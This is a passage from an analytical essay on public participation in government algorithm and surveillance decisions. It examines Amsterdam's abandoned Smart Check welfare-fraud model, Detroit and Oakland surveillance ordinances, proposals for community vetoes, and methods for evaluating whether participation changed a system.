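Ofqual could have combined a broad consultation with a jury that examined cases in detail. It was testing its models on earlier years' results, for which it knew the real exam grades, so it could have shown some anonymous cases to a small panel of students, parents and teachers. These could have included a strong student at a school with weak past results, and Ofqual could have asked the panel what should happen to that student. The Office for Statistics Regulation considers the 2020 concerns about individual cases to have been predictable, and recommends that government develop guidance on testing whether the public will accept a model.

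Such a panel would have had to work remotely and within weeks. It might have found no good answer, since accepting every teacher's grade would reward the most generous schools and make it harder for students from other years to compete. But it could have pressed for a workable appeal before results day, or for universities to hold places open. It might also have asked whether similar national results were worth their effect on some students, but the minister had settled that question before the consultation began.

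## Giving participants the power to refuse: Amsterdam, Detroit and Oakland

Ofqual asked the public how to keep grades in line with earlier years, but not whether it should. In Amsterdam, an official advisory group that included benefit recipients studied a planned decision system and told the city not to use it. The position that an agency should not build or use a system at all is known as *refusal*. The city accepted some of the group's criticisms of the design but continued the project. It abandoned the project 20 months later because it could not show that the system was free of discrimination.

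### What Amsterdam wanted to build

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. They may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the payment may be delayed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

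Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of those cases. It projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since recipients have to repay any overpayment. Supporters could therefore argue that the system served recipients as well as taxpayers.

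The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 variables included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up separate contributions from the variables, so staff could see what raised a score. The model could not refuse anyone's benefit. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

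Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which authorities, relying partly on an algorithm's risk profiles, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-care benefit fraud. The city itself had used an older scorecard that treated gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as signs of risk.

### The advice to stop

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. It advised the city on work and benefits, whether or not the city had asked. In late 2021 the Smart Check team explained the system's purpose, data and bias analysis to the council and answered its questions. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, remembered the members asking, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Two more meetings did not persuade them,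 and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents research and projects in the city, members also considered it discriminatory to treat facts such as someone's year of birth as a sign of risk, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

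The 3% figure means that the city would have profiled 1,000 applicants to find about 30 fraudsters. However, caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications, and the model also looked for honest mistakes, which the 3% may leave out. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a caseworker can respond to something odd in an application, whereas the model rates applicants by their resemblance to people the city investigated in the past.

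The city reduced the number of variables, removed age and other facts that could introduce bias, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it did not follow the main advice. Removing age addressed the complaint about age, but not the objection to profiling applicants in this way.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and very afraid of another scandal. That fear was reasonable a year after the last scandal had brought down the government, and the council had given specific reasons.

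Other bodies gave their approval, including the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte. The elected city council had no vote at this stage. Its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide.

### Choosing which errors to equalise

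After the Participation Council withdrew, the city tested its first model for bias. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and calculated several fairness measures from them.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
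| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The model's false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other three measures. Going by these figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch applicants warranted investigation. When base rates differ like this, the four measures cannot all be equal across the two groups.

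The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure gave too much weight to efficiency and too little to the effect on vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible, and the city explained it better than most agencies do.

Someone with a correct application might still have preferred the false positive rate, which counts wrong flags only among applicants who did not need investigating. The false positive share divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people who should be investigated. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when measured by the share, and 1.7 times as likely when measured by the rate. If the city had equalised the share at 14% in these data, a non-Dutch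 applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 35% chance of a flag, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

Benefit recipients would have had useful things to say about this choice, but the council had stopped taking part. Walking out was consistent with its advice, but it meant that the city chose the measure without the council. That is a serious drawback of refusing without the power to make the refusal binding.

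The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not fix this, so they *reweighted* the training data. They gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among past cases that had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. If, for example, a mistake by a non-Western applicant counts as 0.8 of a case and a correct application as 1.2, the model learns a weaker link between mistakes and characteristics common among these applicants.

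In tests, this almost removed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The first model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and this bias got worse. The city had not looked at parents in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, worried that a model that was fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that these biases would be hard to detect.

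The city also ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers, and 20% more accurate in internal tests, so the city went ahead with the pilot.

### Two accounts of the pilot

The sources differ even on the pilot's dates. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August 2023, openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

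The accounts also differ on whether the model worked. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but the evaluation could not establish whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, but their chance of finding a problem barely changed. The Pulitzer Center likewise reports that the model flagged more people and was no better than a caseworker at choosing whom to investigate.

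If investigations rise and the share that find a problem stays the same, the number of needless investigations must rise too. The two accounts therefore contradict each other on false positives, unless they used different comparisons. They may have, because sources also disagree about the pilot's design. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left no direct comparison.

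The Lighthouse account is probably more reliable, since anyone can inspect the counts behind it. It also plausibly attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. But the city ran the calculations itself and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, so there is some doubt. According to the register's entry, the model was also more effective than staff, but the entry describes the pilot as still to be evaluated, so it is not evidence of how the pilot went.

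The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. These results are consistent with the city's verdict that the bias analysis was inconclusive, because a pilot of 1,600 people can easily be too small to show whether a system is fair. Suppose that 800 of the applicants were women and 800 were men, and that the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. That would be a 22% gap, but with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large nearly one time in five.

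### Stopping, and going back to caseworkers

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city end the project, because the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The team had wanted about another 12 months to improve the model. After a technical session for councillors in March 2024, the city council agreed on 17 April to end the work permanently.

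The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The figure is rough because existing staff did much of the work. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more people to contact residents in person.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the decision hard to accept. The city went back to caseworkers it had found to be biased in its own analysis, and he thought many of de Zwart's criticisms of the model also applied to them. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

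Van der Vliet answered that the council had always said the existing system was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

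That is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, because someone can reject a new tool without approving of the old process. But it does little to protect women from needless investigation by caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times, so by mid-2025 it had ended Smart Check without publishing a plan to correct the bias the project had uncovered.

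Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. If the city reverses that decision, the Participation Council, the group that refused, will not be able to advise it, because the city discontinued the council as of 2024.

### Detroit: a hearing and an exception

Police technology is a useful comparison because some American cities have written public involvement into law. Detroit did not yet have such a law in 2017, when its police signed a contract for facial recognition software without public input or the city council's approval. The police connected the software to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Opponents organised for years and testified at several council hearings, but the council renewed the contract in September 2020.

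Pandey and Saxena examine what was said at that vote. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate, explaining his vote, said victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. Victims are stakeholders too, and few of them attend hearings about software. But with this reason Tate did not answer Petty's point about bias. Bias also matters to victims, because a false match can send the police after the wrong person.

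In 2021 the campaign won an ordinance on community input over government surveillance. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys any new surveillance technology. The police can go ahead without approval in "exigent circumstances", but Pandey and Saxena report that the ordinance lets the police decide what those are and moves the approval process into closed session. Petty predicted that repeated extensions would let the police get around the rule. An emergency exception is reasonable, since the police can't wait for a public hearing during a hostage-taking, but letting them decide when it applies weakens a rule meant to restrain them.

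After public hearings in Detroit, the council can still decide either way. In June 2026 it considered ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire. *Detroit City Council renews ShotSpotter after emotional testimony, heated council debate* (Osborne and Herak, 2026) describes testimony from residents and sharp questions from some members about cost and effectiveness. The council extended the contract by nine months. The vote was 5–4 and the cost was $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). The close vote and short extension give opponents a real chance of winning next time, but they will have to persuade a council member because they have no right to refuse the system themselves.

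### Oakland: advice the council must consider

Oakland, California, gives a citizen body a formal role in the decision. In 2013 the city planned a surveillance centre that would have combined more than 700 cameras, including some at schools and public housing, with licence plate readers and facial recognition. After protests, the city council limited the centre to the port and airport, and in 2016 it created a permanent, nine-seat Privacy Advisory Commission.

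The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires staff to give the commission a report on a new surveillance technology's likely impact and a draft policy for its use before the city acquires it. The report must cover alternatives, including ones that involve no new technology. The commission then recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. The council may approve the technology only after considering that recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil liberties are safe, and that no alternative would work as well with less harm.

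Oakland also has an emergency exception, but it is narrower than Detroit's. The ordinance defines an emergency as a situation involving danger of death or serious injury. Staff must stop using the technology when the emergency ends, report to the commission afterwards, and normally return any equipment within seven days. A similar exception covers events that attract 10,000 people or more.

These rules had results. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reports that the council adopted a policy, drafted by the commission, that requires the police to get a warrant before using a device that locates mobile phones. The police had been using such devices since 2006. The commission also uncovered an agreement with the federal immigration agency, and the council later ended it.

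Commissioners are unpaid and depend on the departments they oversee for information. Brian Hofer, the chair, had been asking for records on the police's licence plate readers since 2019, and the department told him to file a public records request like anyone else. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. Instead, a city council committee told the police to supply the documents. When some arrived that August, they showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the data and that the police were keeping it for two years, although their own policy set a six-month limit. The department admitted that nobody had carried out the audits for 2016 to 2018.

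The commission had no lawyer and no full-time employee, while Seattle had three people working full time on its surveillance ordinance. Joe DeVries, Oakland's chief privacy officer, attributed the trouble to missteps and misunderstandings, not obstruction. He may be right, but delay did the police little harm either way, because the ordinance lets a department keep using technology it already had until the council votes on it. If the commission makes no recommendation on a proposal within 90 days, staff can take it to the council anyway. This prevents the volunteer commissioners from blocking a proposal by doing nothing, but they may have to advise before they get the facts they are waiting for.

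Commissioners, like anyone else, have the unusual power to sue the city for breaking the ordinance. Hofer did so in September 2021, as a private individual and head of the campaign group Secure Justice, and the city settled in 2024. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that the group went back to court in November 2025, alleging that the city had been breaching the settlement ever since it was reached and that the police had shared location data with federal and out-of-state agencies.

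Meanwhile, the council rejected the commission's advice on a larger issue. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a police plan to expand a network of cameras from the company Flock Safety, and a council committee then split 2–2, according to Piedmont Exedra. Hofer and another commissioner, Sean Everhart, resigned over a growing emphasis on mass surveillance at both the council and the commission, Local News Matters reports. In December the full council approved the plan 7–1 after four hours of discussion, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. Members also introduced amendments to keep the data from federal agencies and police in other states, according to Kurrant's *Oakland Approves $2.25 Million Contract For Citywide AI Powered Cameras*. The council could approve the plan against the commission's advice because the ordinance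 only requires it to consider that advice.

In 2026 the commission was more favourable. In June all five members present endorsed the police's annual report on licence plate readers, finding that civil liberties were safe, according to the draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The agenda for the next meeting, on 2 July, included allegations that two intelligence-sharing organisations had accessed the Flock data illegally. The mayor had meanwhile nominated two new commissioners. A resident's comment on the City of Oakland's *Appointments To Privacy Advisory Commission* objected that both worked for the same company, one in a leadership role over the other.

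One vote was on an annual report and the other on a new contract, so they do not prove that the commission changed its principles. But a commission can behave very differently after a few resignations and appointments, even if its powers stay the same, and this would matter much more if its decisions were binding.

### Should affected people have a veto?

| | Who can object | What officials must do before going ahead | Emergency exception |
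|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, 2022 | Benefit recipients and advocates on an advisory council | Nothing that made the advice binding | Not relevant |
| Detroit, since 2021 | Anyone, at a public hearing | Hold the hearing and a council vote | Yes; the police decide what counts |
| Oakland, since 2018 | Volunteer commissioners, and the public at a hearing | Consider the commission's advice and make findings on benefits, rights and alternatives | Yes; the ordinance defines it |

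None of these arrangements lets participants stop a system themselves. The case for giving them that power is strongest when the system is experimental. Amsterdam tested an unproven model on welfare applicants who needed the money and, unlike patients offered an experimental drug, could not realistically refuse. A veto for a group that represents applicants would be a rough substitute for each applicant's choice to refuse.

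A veto held by 15 people would represent applicants only roughly, because applicants disagree. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024. Some of them may have been through a needless investigation and would gladly have tried a model meant to reduce the number of such investigations. The 15 would decide for all the recipients, who could not vote them out unless the city also held elections for the seats.

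A veto would also improve participants' bargaining position. Oakland's police could keep commissioners waiting for documents because the cameras stayed on in the meantime. If the police had been required to turn the cameras off until the commission had what it needed, they would probably have sent the documents sooner. A rule that no system may run without complete records would have much the same effect, and it would be easier to defend to voters than a power to refuse for any reason.

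The usual objection to a veto is that it lets a small, unelected group overrule representatives of the whole public. That describes Oakland well. Eight elected members debated the cameras in public and seven voted for them, and they have to answer to residents who fear crime as well as to those who fear surveillance. Four commissioners could have blocked them under a veto. Nor would these four necessarily have been the people most exposed to the cameras, since most commissioners in 2021 had professional experience of privacy or technology. (Hofer had both kinds of experience. In 2019 sheriff's deputies stopped him at gunpoint because a plate reader had wrongly identified his rental car as stolen.)

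The objection fits Amsterdam much less well. The elected council there had not yet heard of the project, so the Participation Council's refusal would have overruled only a city department. IJmker complained that officials had followed many protocols without ever putting the political questions, such as when profiling is justified, to the politicians. This supports giving the decision to elected members, but also shows that they may never get to make it unless someone can force the question onto their agenda.

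Accountability does sometimes influence what elected politicians do. Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Members of an advisory group with a veto would face no such criticism if they blocked a system that would have spared people needless investigations. A veto over new systems also leaves the existing process unchanged, and in Amsterdam that process was biased. A fairer version would require the group to examine evidence on both the new system and the existing process, and would let it demand changes to the existing one.

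One compromise is a *suspensive veto*. The group's refusal would halt a project until the elected council had debated the reasons in public and voted to continue, perhaps by a two-thirds majority. In Amsterdam, this would have put Smart Check before the city council in the spring of 2022, a year before its members heard of it and before the city had spent money on a pilot. In Oakland, it would have changed nothing, because seven of eight votes is more than two-thirds. In Detroit, a body with this power could have stopped the ShotSpotter extension, which had five votes out of nine. Whether that would have been a good result depends on how well the microphones work and how much weight their supporters' views deserve, so the size of the required majority needs as much thought as the veto itself.

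Refusing early can also prevent useful testing. If Amsterdam had stopped in March 2022, it would probably not have tested its caseworkers for bias when it did. A suspensive veto could allow for this by applying only to live use. The city's first tests had no consequences for applicants, so it could have run them and shown the results to the Participation Council before asking again. But the reweighted model looked fair and accurate in those tests, and the pilot results did not support this. Members who refused despite good test results would have had a point, but they would have seemed unreasonable at the time.

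An elected council can also write a refusal into law. Oakland banned facial recognition in 2019, and the 2021 ordinance extended the ban to other kinds of remote biometric surveillance and to software that predicts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The ban applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the chapter, so the emergency exception does not override it. All eight members listed in the record voted for it. The ban protects residents more firmly than a recommendation from the commission could, and people who want the technology back can campaign for a council that would repeal it.

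## Judging whether participation changed the system

Amsterdam eventually abandoned Smart Check, as the Participation Council had advised, but this does not show that the council caused the city to do so. To judge whether participation changed a system, an evaluator has to trace what people asked for through the decisions that followed.

An evaluator can judge whether participation changed the system by tracing what happened to each piece of input. Counts of meetings or participants don't show this. The input may have changed a decision, such as whether to launch, or a parameter, such as a variable or a threshold. If the agency rejected the input, it should have replied with reasons. Input that led to neither a change nor a reasoned reply had no visible effect.

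*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a similar question in a scoring guide for outside assessors, who check how much of the relevant stakeholders' input reached the final statistical modelling decisions. A drawback of scoring by quantity is that stakeholders disagree. The 12 people Cheng and colleagues interviewed about child protection split evenly over whether an algorithm should consider race, so no developer could have followed them all. A good reason for rejecting input should therefore count in an agency's favour.

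### Four things to look for

Mushkani (2026) presents an atlas of participatory AI projects in *Voices in the Loop* and proposes that a record of participation should include at least the project's stage, the groups that took part, the decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. The table applies these criteria to four systems.

| System | Stage | Who took part | Decisions influenced | How input became a decision |
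|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles housing form | Problem definition and design | A board made up mostly of people who had been homeless, and a planning group | The outcome to predict; the number and wording of questions | Choice among five prepared options, objections to a draft, votes |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Design, before the pilot | A council that included benefit recipients | Possibly the removal of age and other variables; not whether to go ahead | Advice that officials could reject |
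| Allegheny screening tool | Meetings during development | Mainly staff, service providers and advocates | None identified | Not recorded |
| WeBuildAI food charity | Model building | Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations | How much distance, poverty and other facts count | Each person's model ranks the options, and a vote combines the rankings |

The food charity's record is the most complete, because Lee and colleagues turned each participant's judgments into a model with a known share of the vote. An evaluator could remove the volunteers' models, rerun the simulation and count how many donations would have gone elsewhere. But the people who eat the food were not modeled, so even a full record can describe a process that left out those with the most at stake. Mushkani presents the four items as a minimum for documentation, not a certificate of quality.

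In Los Angeles, the researchers had no statistical reason to add the ten extra questions, so the longer form is good evidence that participation influenced the system, but it does little to show that the change was beneficial.

It is harder to tell whether participation changed Amsterdam's system. Removing age matches one of the council's objections, but developers worried about bias might have removed it anyway. An evaluator would want to see the plans from before the meetings and any written reply from the city to the advice to stop.

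The Allegheny row is based on county documents that Pandey and Saxena examined. The county counted six meetings about the project, including three early meetings with "key external stakeholders". Its process evaluation lists them as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. At community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families. Presenters explained that it used only data the county already had, which may have reassured people but did not change the tool.

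### Checking that a change lasts

Developers can also undo a change by accident when they update a model. Mushkani (2026) therefore proposes a stricter record, called a Participation Ledger, in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*. The ledger links each contribution to a change in the system, and each change to a test that people can rerun on later versions.

Suppose claimants tell DWP that its model for advances flags too many people who have just moved house, and the department drops a variable in response. It also stores 200 past requests from recent movers, of which the old model flags 60 and the new one 35. If a retrained model flags 55 a year later, most of the improvement has gone, and the department can see which complaint it needs to reopen. Under the proposal, an authorised community representative could ask for a pause, although only an organisation that had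 agreed to honour such requests would have to comply.

Few projects keep a record like this. Mushkani checked the public documents of four participatory projects on urban planning and public space. Three gave partial information on how contributions led to particular changes, and one gave none. Only one explained how it compensated participants.

The ledger has not had a long-term trial in a live public service. It records what developers say they changed in response to a contribution, but this does not prove that the contribution caused the change. Mushkani warns that organisations may focus on filling in the ledger's fields instead of sharing power.

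### What two surveys of practice found

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. They found that most projects only consulted people, which is the first level on a scale that continues through including them and collaborating with them to letting them own the process.

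All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, for example how the system explains its outputs. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of them. In 68, researchers asked about people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and in 57 of those they asked only once. No project let participants rule out AI. This is partly because of how the sample was selected. Papers qualified only if they described the design of an AI system, so a project whose participants persuaded the team not to build one would probably have been excluded.

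Many interviewees had wanted to share more power but faced deadlines, funding limits or managers' targets. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues argue that this isn't always true, since a token exercise can use up people's time and crowd out a more serious one.

Mushkani's atlas gives a more encouraging picture. Of its 131 projects, 39 are community-led and only six are public consultations.

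| | Delgado and colleagues | Mushkani's atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 80 research papers | 131 projects |
| Condition for inclusion | Use of participatory methods to design an AI system | A documented way for affected people, community representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions |
| Participation in the system's purpose | 8 (10%) involved people in order to shape scope and purpose | 85 (65%) record it in problem formulation |
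| Participation in the model | 8 (10%) took input on the type of model, features, objectives or thresholds | 9 (7%) record it in model development, 16 (12%) in training |

Different inclusion criteria could explain most of the gap between the survey and the atlas in how often participants influence a system's purpose. For example, participants might have a documented influence on something in 150 of 1,000 projects that call themselves participatory, and influence the system's purpose in 100 of those 150. A survey of all 1,000 would correctly report that participants influence the purpose in 10% of projects, while an atlas limited to the 150 would correctly report 67%.

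The samples also differ. Delgado and colleagues searched computing conferences, where many papers are about interfaces, while Mushkani used a wider range of sources, including non-profits' websites and public registers of algorithms. A project can also involve people in problem formulation without letting them decide what the problem is.

Neither sample can show how common participation is in public services, because an agency that buys a system without consulting anyone will not write a paper about participatory design and does not qualify for the atlas. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and four countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the 131 projects. Mushkani states that the atlas is not a census and marks 24 of its records as candidates for further review.

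In both samples, participants seldom had a say in the model itself. This is probably the most reliable finding here, because two samples with such different biases are unlikely to show the same pattern by chance. It is also worrying for public services, because developers usually choose the fairness measure and how to weight errors while building the model.

### Legitimacy without power

Critics use the term *participation-washing* when an organisation presents a project as participatory although the people involved had no real influence, or got little in return for their work and knowledge. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes the unpaid labour of people who improve a model through their clicks and corrections, often without knowing it. Consultation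 consists of short projects, and justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. They point out that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, these can become a performance in which the experts ignore what people say.

In *Power to the People?*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues trace the problem back to the 1920s, when British colonial governments used the authority of local chiefs to enforce colonial rules. This made the government look participatory, although local people did not control it. They also quote Arnstein's warning that participation without power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered".

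This criticism is right that agencies have an incentive to hold meetings whether or not the meetings change anything. Meetings give an agency an answer when opponents complain that nobody consulted them. After six meetings, it can write, as Allegheny County did, that "community engagement has been a priority".

A consultation can be sincere and still leave a system unchanged, because participants may have liked the plan or asked for something that would have harmed other people. A visible change can also be trivial, as when an agency rewords a letter but keeps the score behind it. Evaluators should look for disagreements over something the agency cared about. If participants sometimes won those disagreements, and the agency otherwise gave reasons that addressed what they had said, the charge of participation-washing is hard to support.

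Judging participation only by whether it changed the system misses some of its benefits. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation can give people confidence, knowledge and useful contacts, that these gains are gradual and hard to measure, and that a crude cost-benefit analysis may make them look like waste. The gains are real, but they go mainly to the few dozen people who take part. A parent whom the model wrongly flags benefits little from another parent's new confidence unless the model or the appeals process also improves.

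### Do official records filter out refusal?

Pandey and Saxena's claim that agencies filter out demands not to use a system is part of a wider explanation of why participation often changes little. They call it the *legibility trap*, and base it on the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify society to administer it. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and input that fits none of its categories is left out. More sincere or skilful facilitators cannot prevent this, because the categories existed before the meeting.

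The researchers examined 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, police policies, ordinances and minutes. Eight are about the Allegheny tool, seven about surveillance in Detroit and seven about surveillance in Oakland. The researchers read each document with five categories in mind, and they illustrate the categories with Allegheny's statement about its six meetings.

| Category | What the researchers look for | In the county's statement |
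|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether community members appear in quotation, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all | The county is the subject; no family appears |
| Input language | The words for what people contributed, from "feedback" to "refusal" | "Priority", and a number of meetings |
| Decision language | How the document justifies decisions | No decision mentioned |
| Structural position | Where community input appears in the document | Prominent |
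| Absence markers | What people said elsewhere that the document leaves out | Anything said at the meetings |

This is a careful way to read an official document, and the absence of affected families from the Allegheny papers is a serious finding. The general argument is less well supported. Pandey and Saxena chose three American cases because they differed in useful ways. That is a reasonable way to show how a mechanism works, but it cannot show how often the mechanism operates. Two people coded the documents and discussed their disagreements, but the paper does not report how often they agreed.

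The selection of documents also causes difficulties. The plan was to include one document by a community group in each case, to show what the official record omits, but all eight documents listed for Allegheny are official or commissioned by the county. The missing objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children, comes from research that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, after five of the eight documents had appeared. For Detroit, the main evidence of how the council handled Tawana Petty's testimony is a report by the local broadcaster WDET, not the council's minutes.

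Other agencies have recorded opposition accurately and then overruled it. Ofqual overruled objections to its ban on appeals against the grading model, and Amsterdam overruled the advice to stop. The agencies didn't need to filter out these objections because the objectors had no power to enforce them. Lack of power may also explain much of what happened in Detroit, where the opposition was on record but lost the vote.

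Pandey and Saxena treat Oakland as a partial exception and identify four conditions behind it: an ordinance that provided for a binding refusal before any particular dispute arose, a reviewing body outside the police, a burden of proof on the city, and annual reports. Their documents end in 2024, before the dispute over the Flock cameras showed that the city council, not the commission, held the power to refuse. The four conditions usefully made officials explain themselves, but they did not give residents the final decision.

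Pandey and Saxena also specify that a single case would prove their paper wrong if a good design process, without outside legal authority, gave a community genuine accountability over a public AI system in use. Los Angeles comes close. Its board had no legal power, and the county's 2026 form still predicts the outcome the board helped choose. But the board cannot make the county publish who gets housed under the form. Whether Los Angeles counts depends on what "genuine" means, and the test would be more convincing if Pandey and Saxena had defined the word in advance.

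They recommend requiring agencies to document publicly when people ask them not to deploy a system, which would improve any record of participation. Mushkani's four-item record would then include the decision to deploy among the decisions that participants tried to influence, along with the agency's answer.

### The missing comparisons

To find out whether participation made a system better, researchers need to compare it with a similar system built without participation. Even a perfect record of participants' influence would not show this. *The Right to AI* (2025) suggests such comparisons, with transparency, fairness and community trust among the outcomes to measure. None of the four systems in the first table has had a full comparison. The closest is the Los Angeles test of nine questions against 19, which covers one piece of input but not the more important choice of what to predict.

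Comparing agencies that chose to involve people with agencies that did not would be misleading. Agencies that involve people are probably more open to criticism and may have more staff, so their systems might have been fairer anyway. If local agencies were about to adopt the same tool, a lottery could decide which of them set up a panel of affected people with a say over the tool's target and threshold. That would be a fair comparison, but it would need many agencies and a funder willing to wait years for the result.

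A single agency could run a much cheaper test. Before the first meeting, its developers would save the version of the system they intended to use. After the meetings, they would run that version and the revised one on the same past cases, then compare the needless flags, the missed cases and the people ranked highest. The comparison would show how the participants' changes affected the decisions, but it would not measure trust or the quality of appeals.

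Someone would still have to choose how to measure improvement. Suppose a panel persuades a court to predict arrests for violence instead of all arrests. The developers' version and the panel's version will probably each be better at predicting the outcome it was built to predict, so comparing their accuracy cannot show which is the improvement. The agency and the panel should agree on which outcomes matter before the comparison, or report the results by both standards.

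Evidence about failures and long-term outcomes is also limited. Sloane and colleagues propose a searchable database of design failures, especially failed participation, so that people in one field can learn from mistakes in another. Mushkani's atlas lists 79 projects as still active and gives an end year for only 29, so it provides little evidence about how long these arrangements last or why they end. Researchers should also consider the burden on participants. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause participation fatigue, and an agency that has worn out its volunteers will find it harder to recruit them for a later decision they could change.
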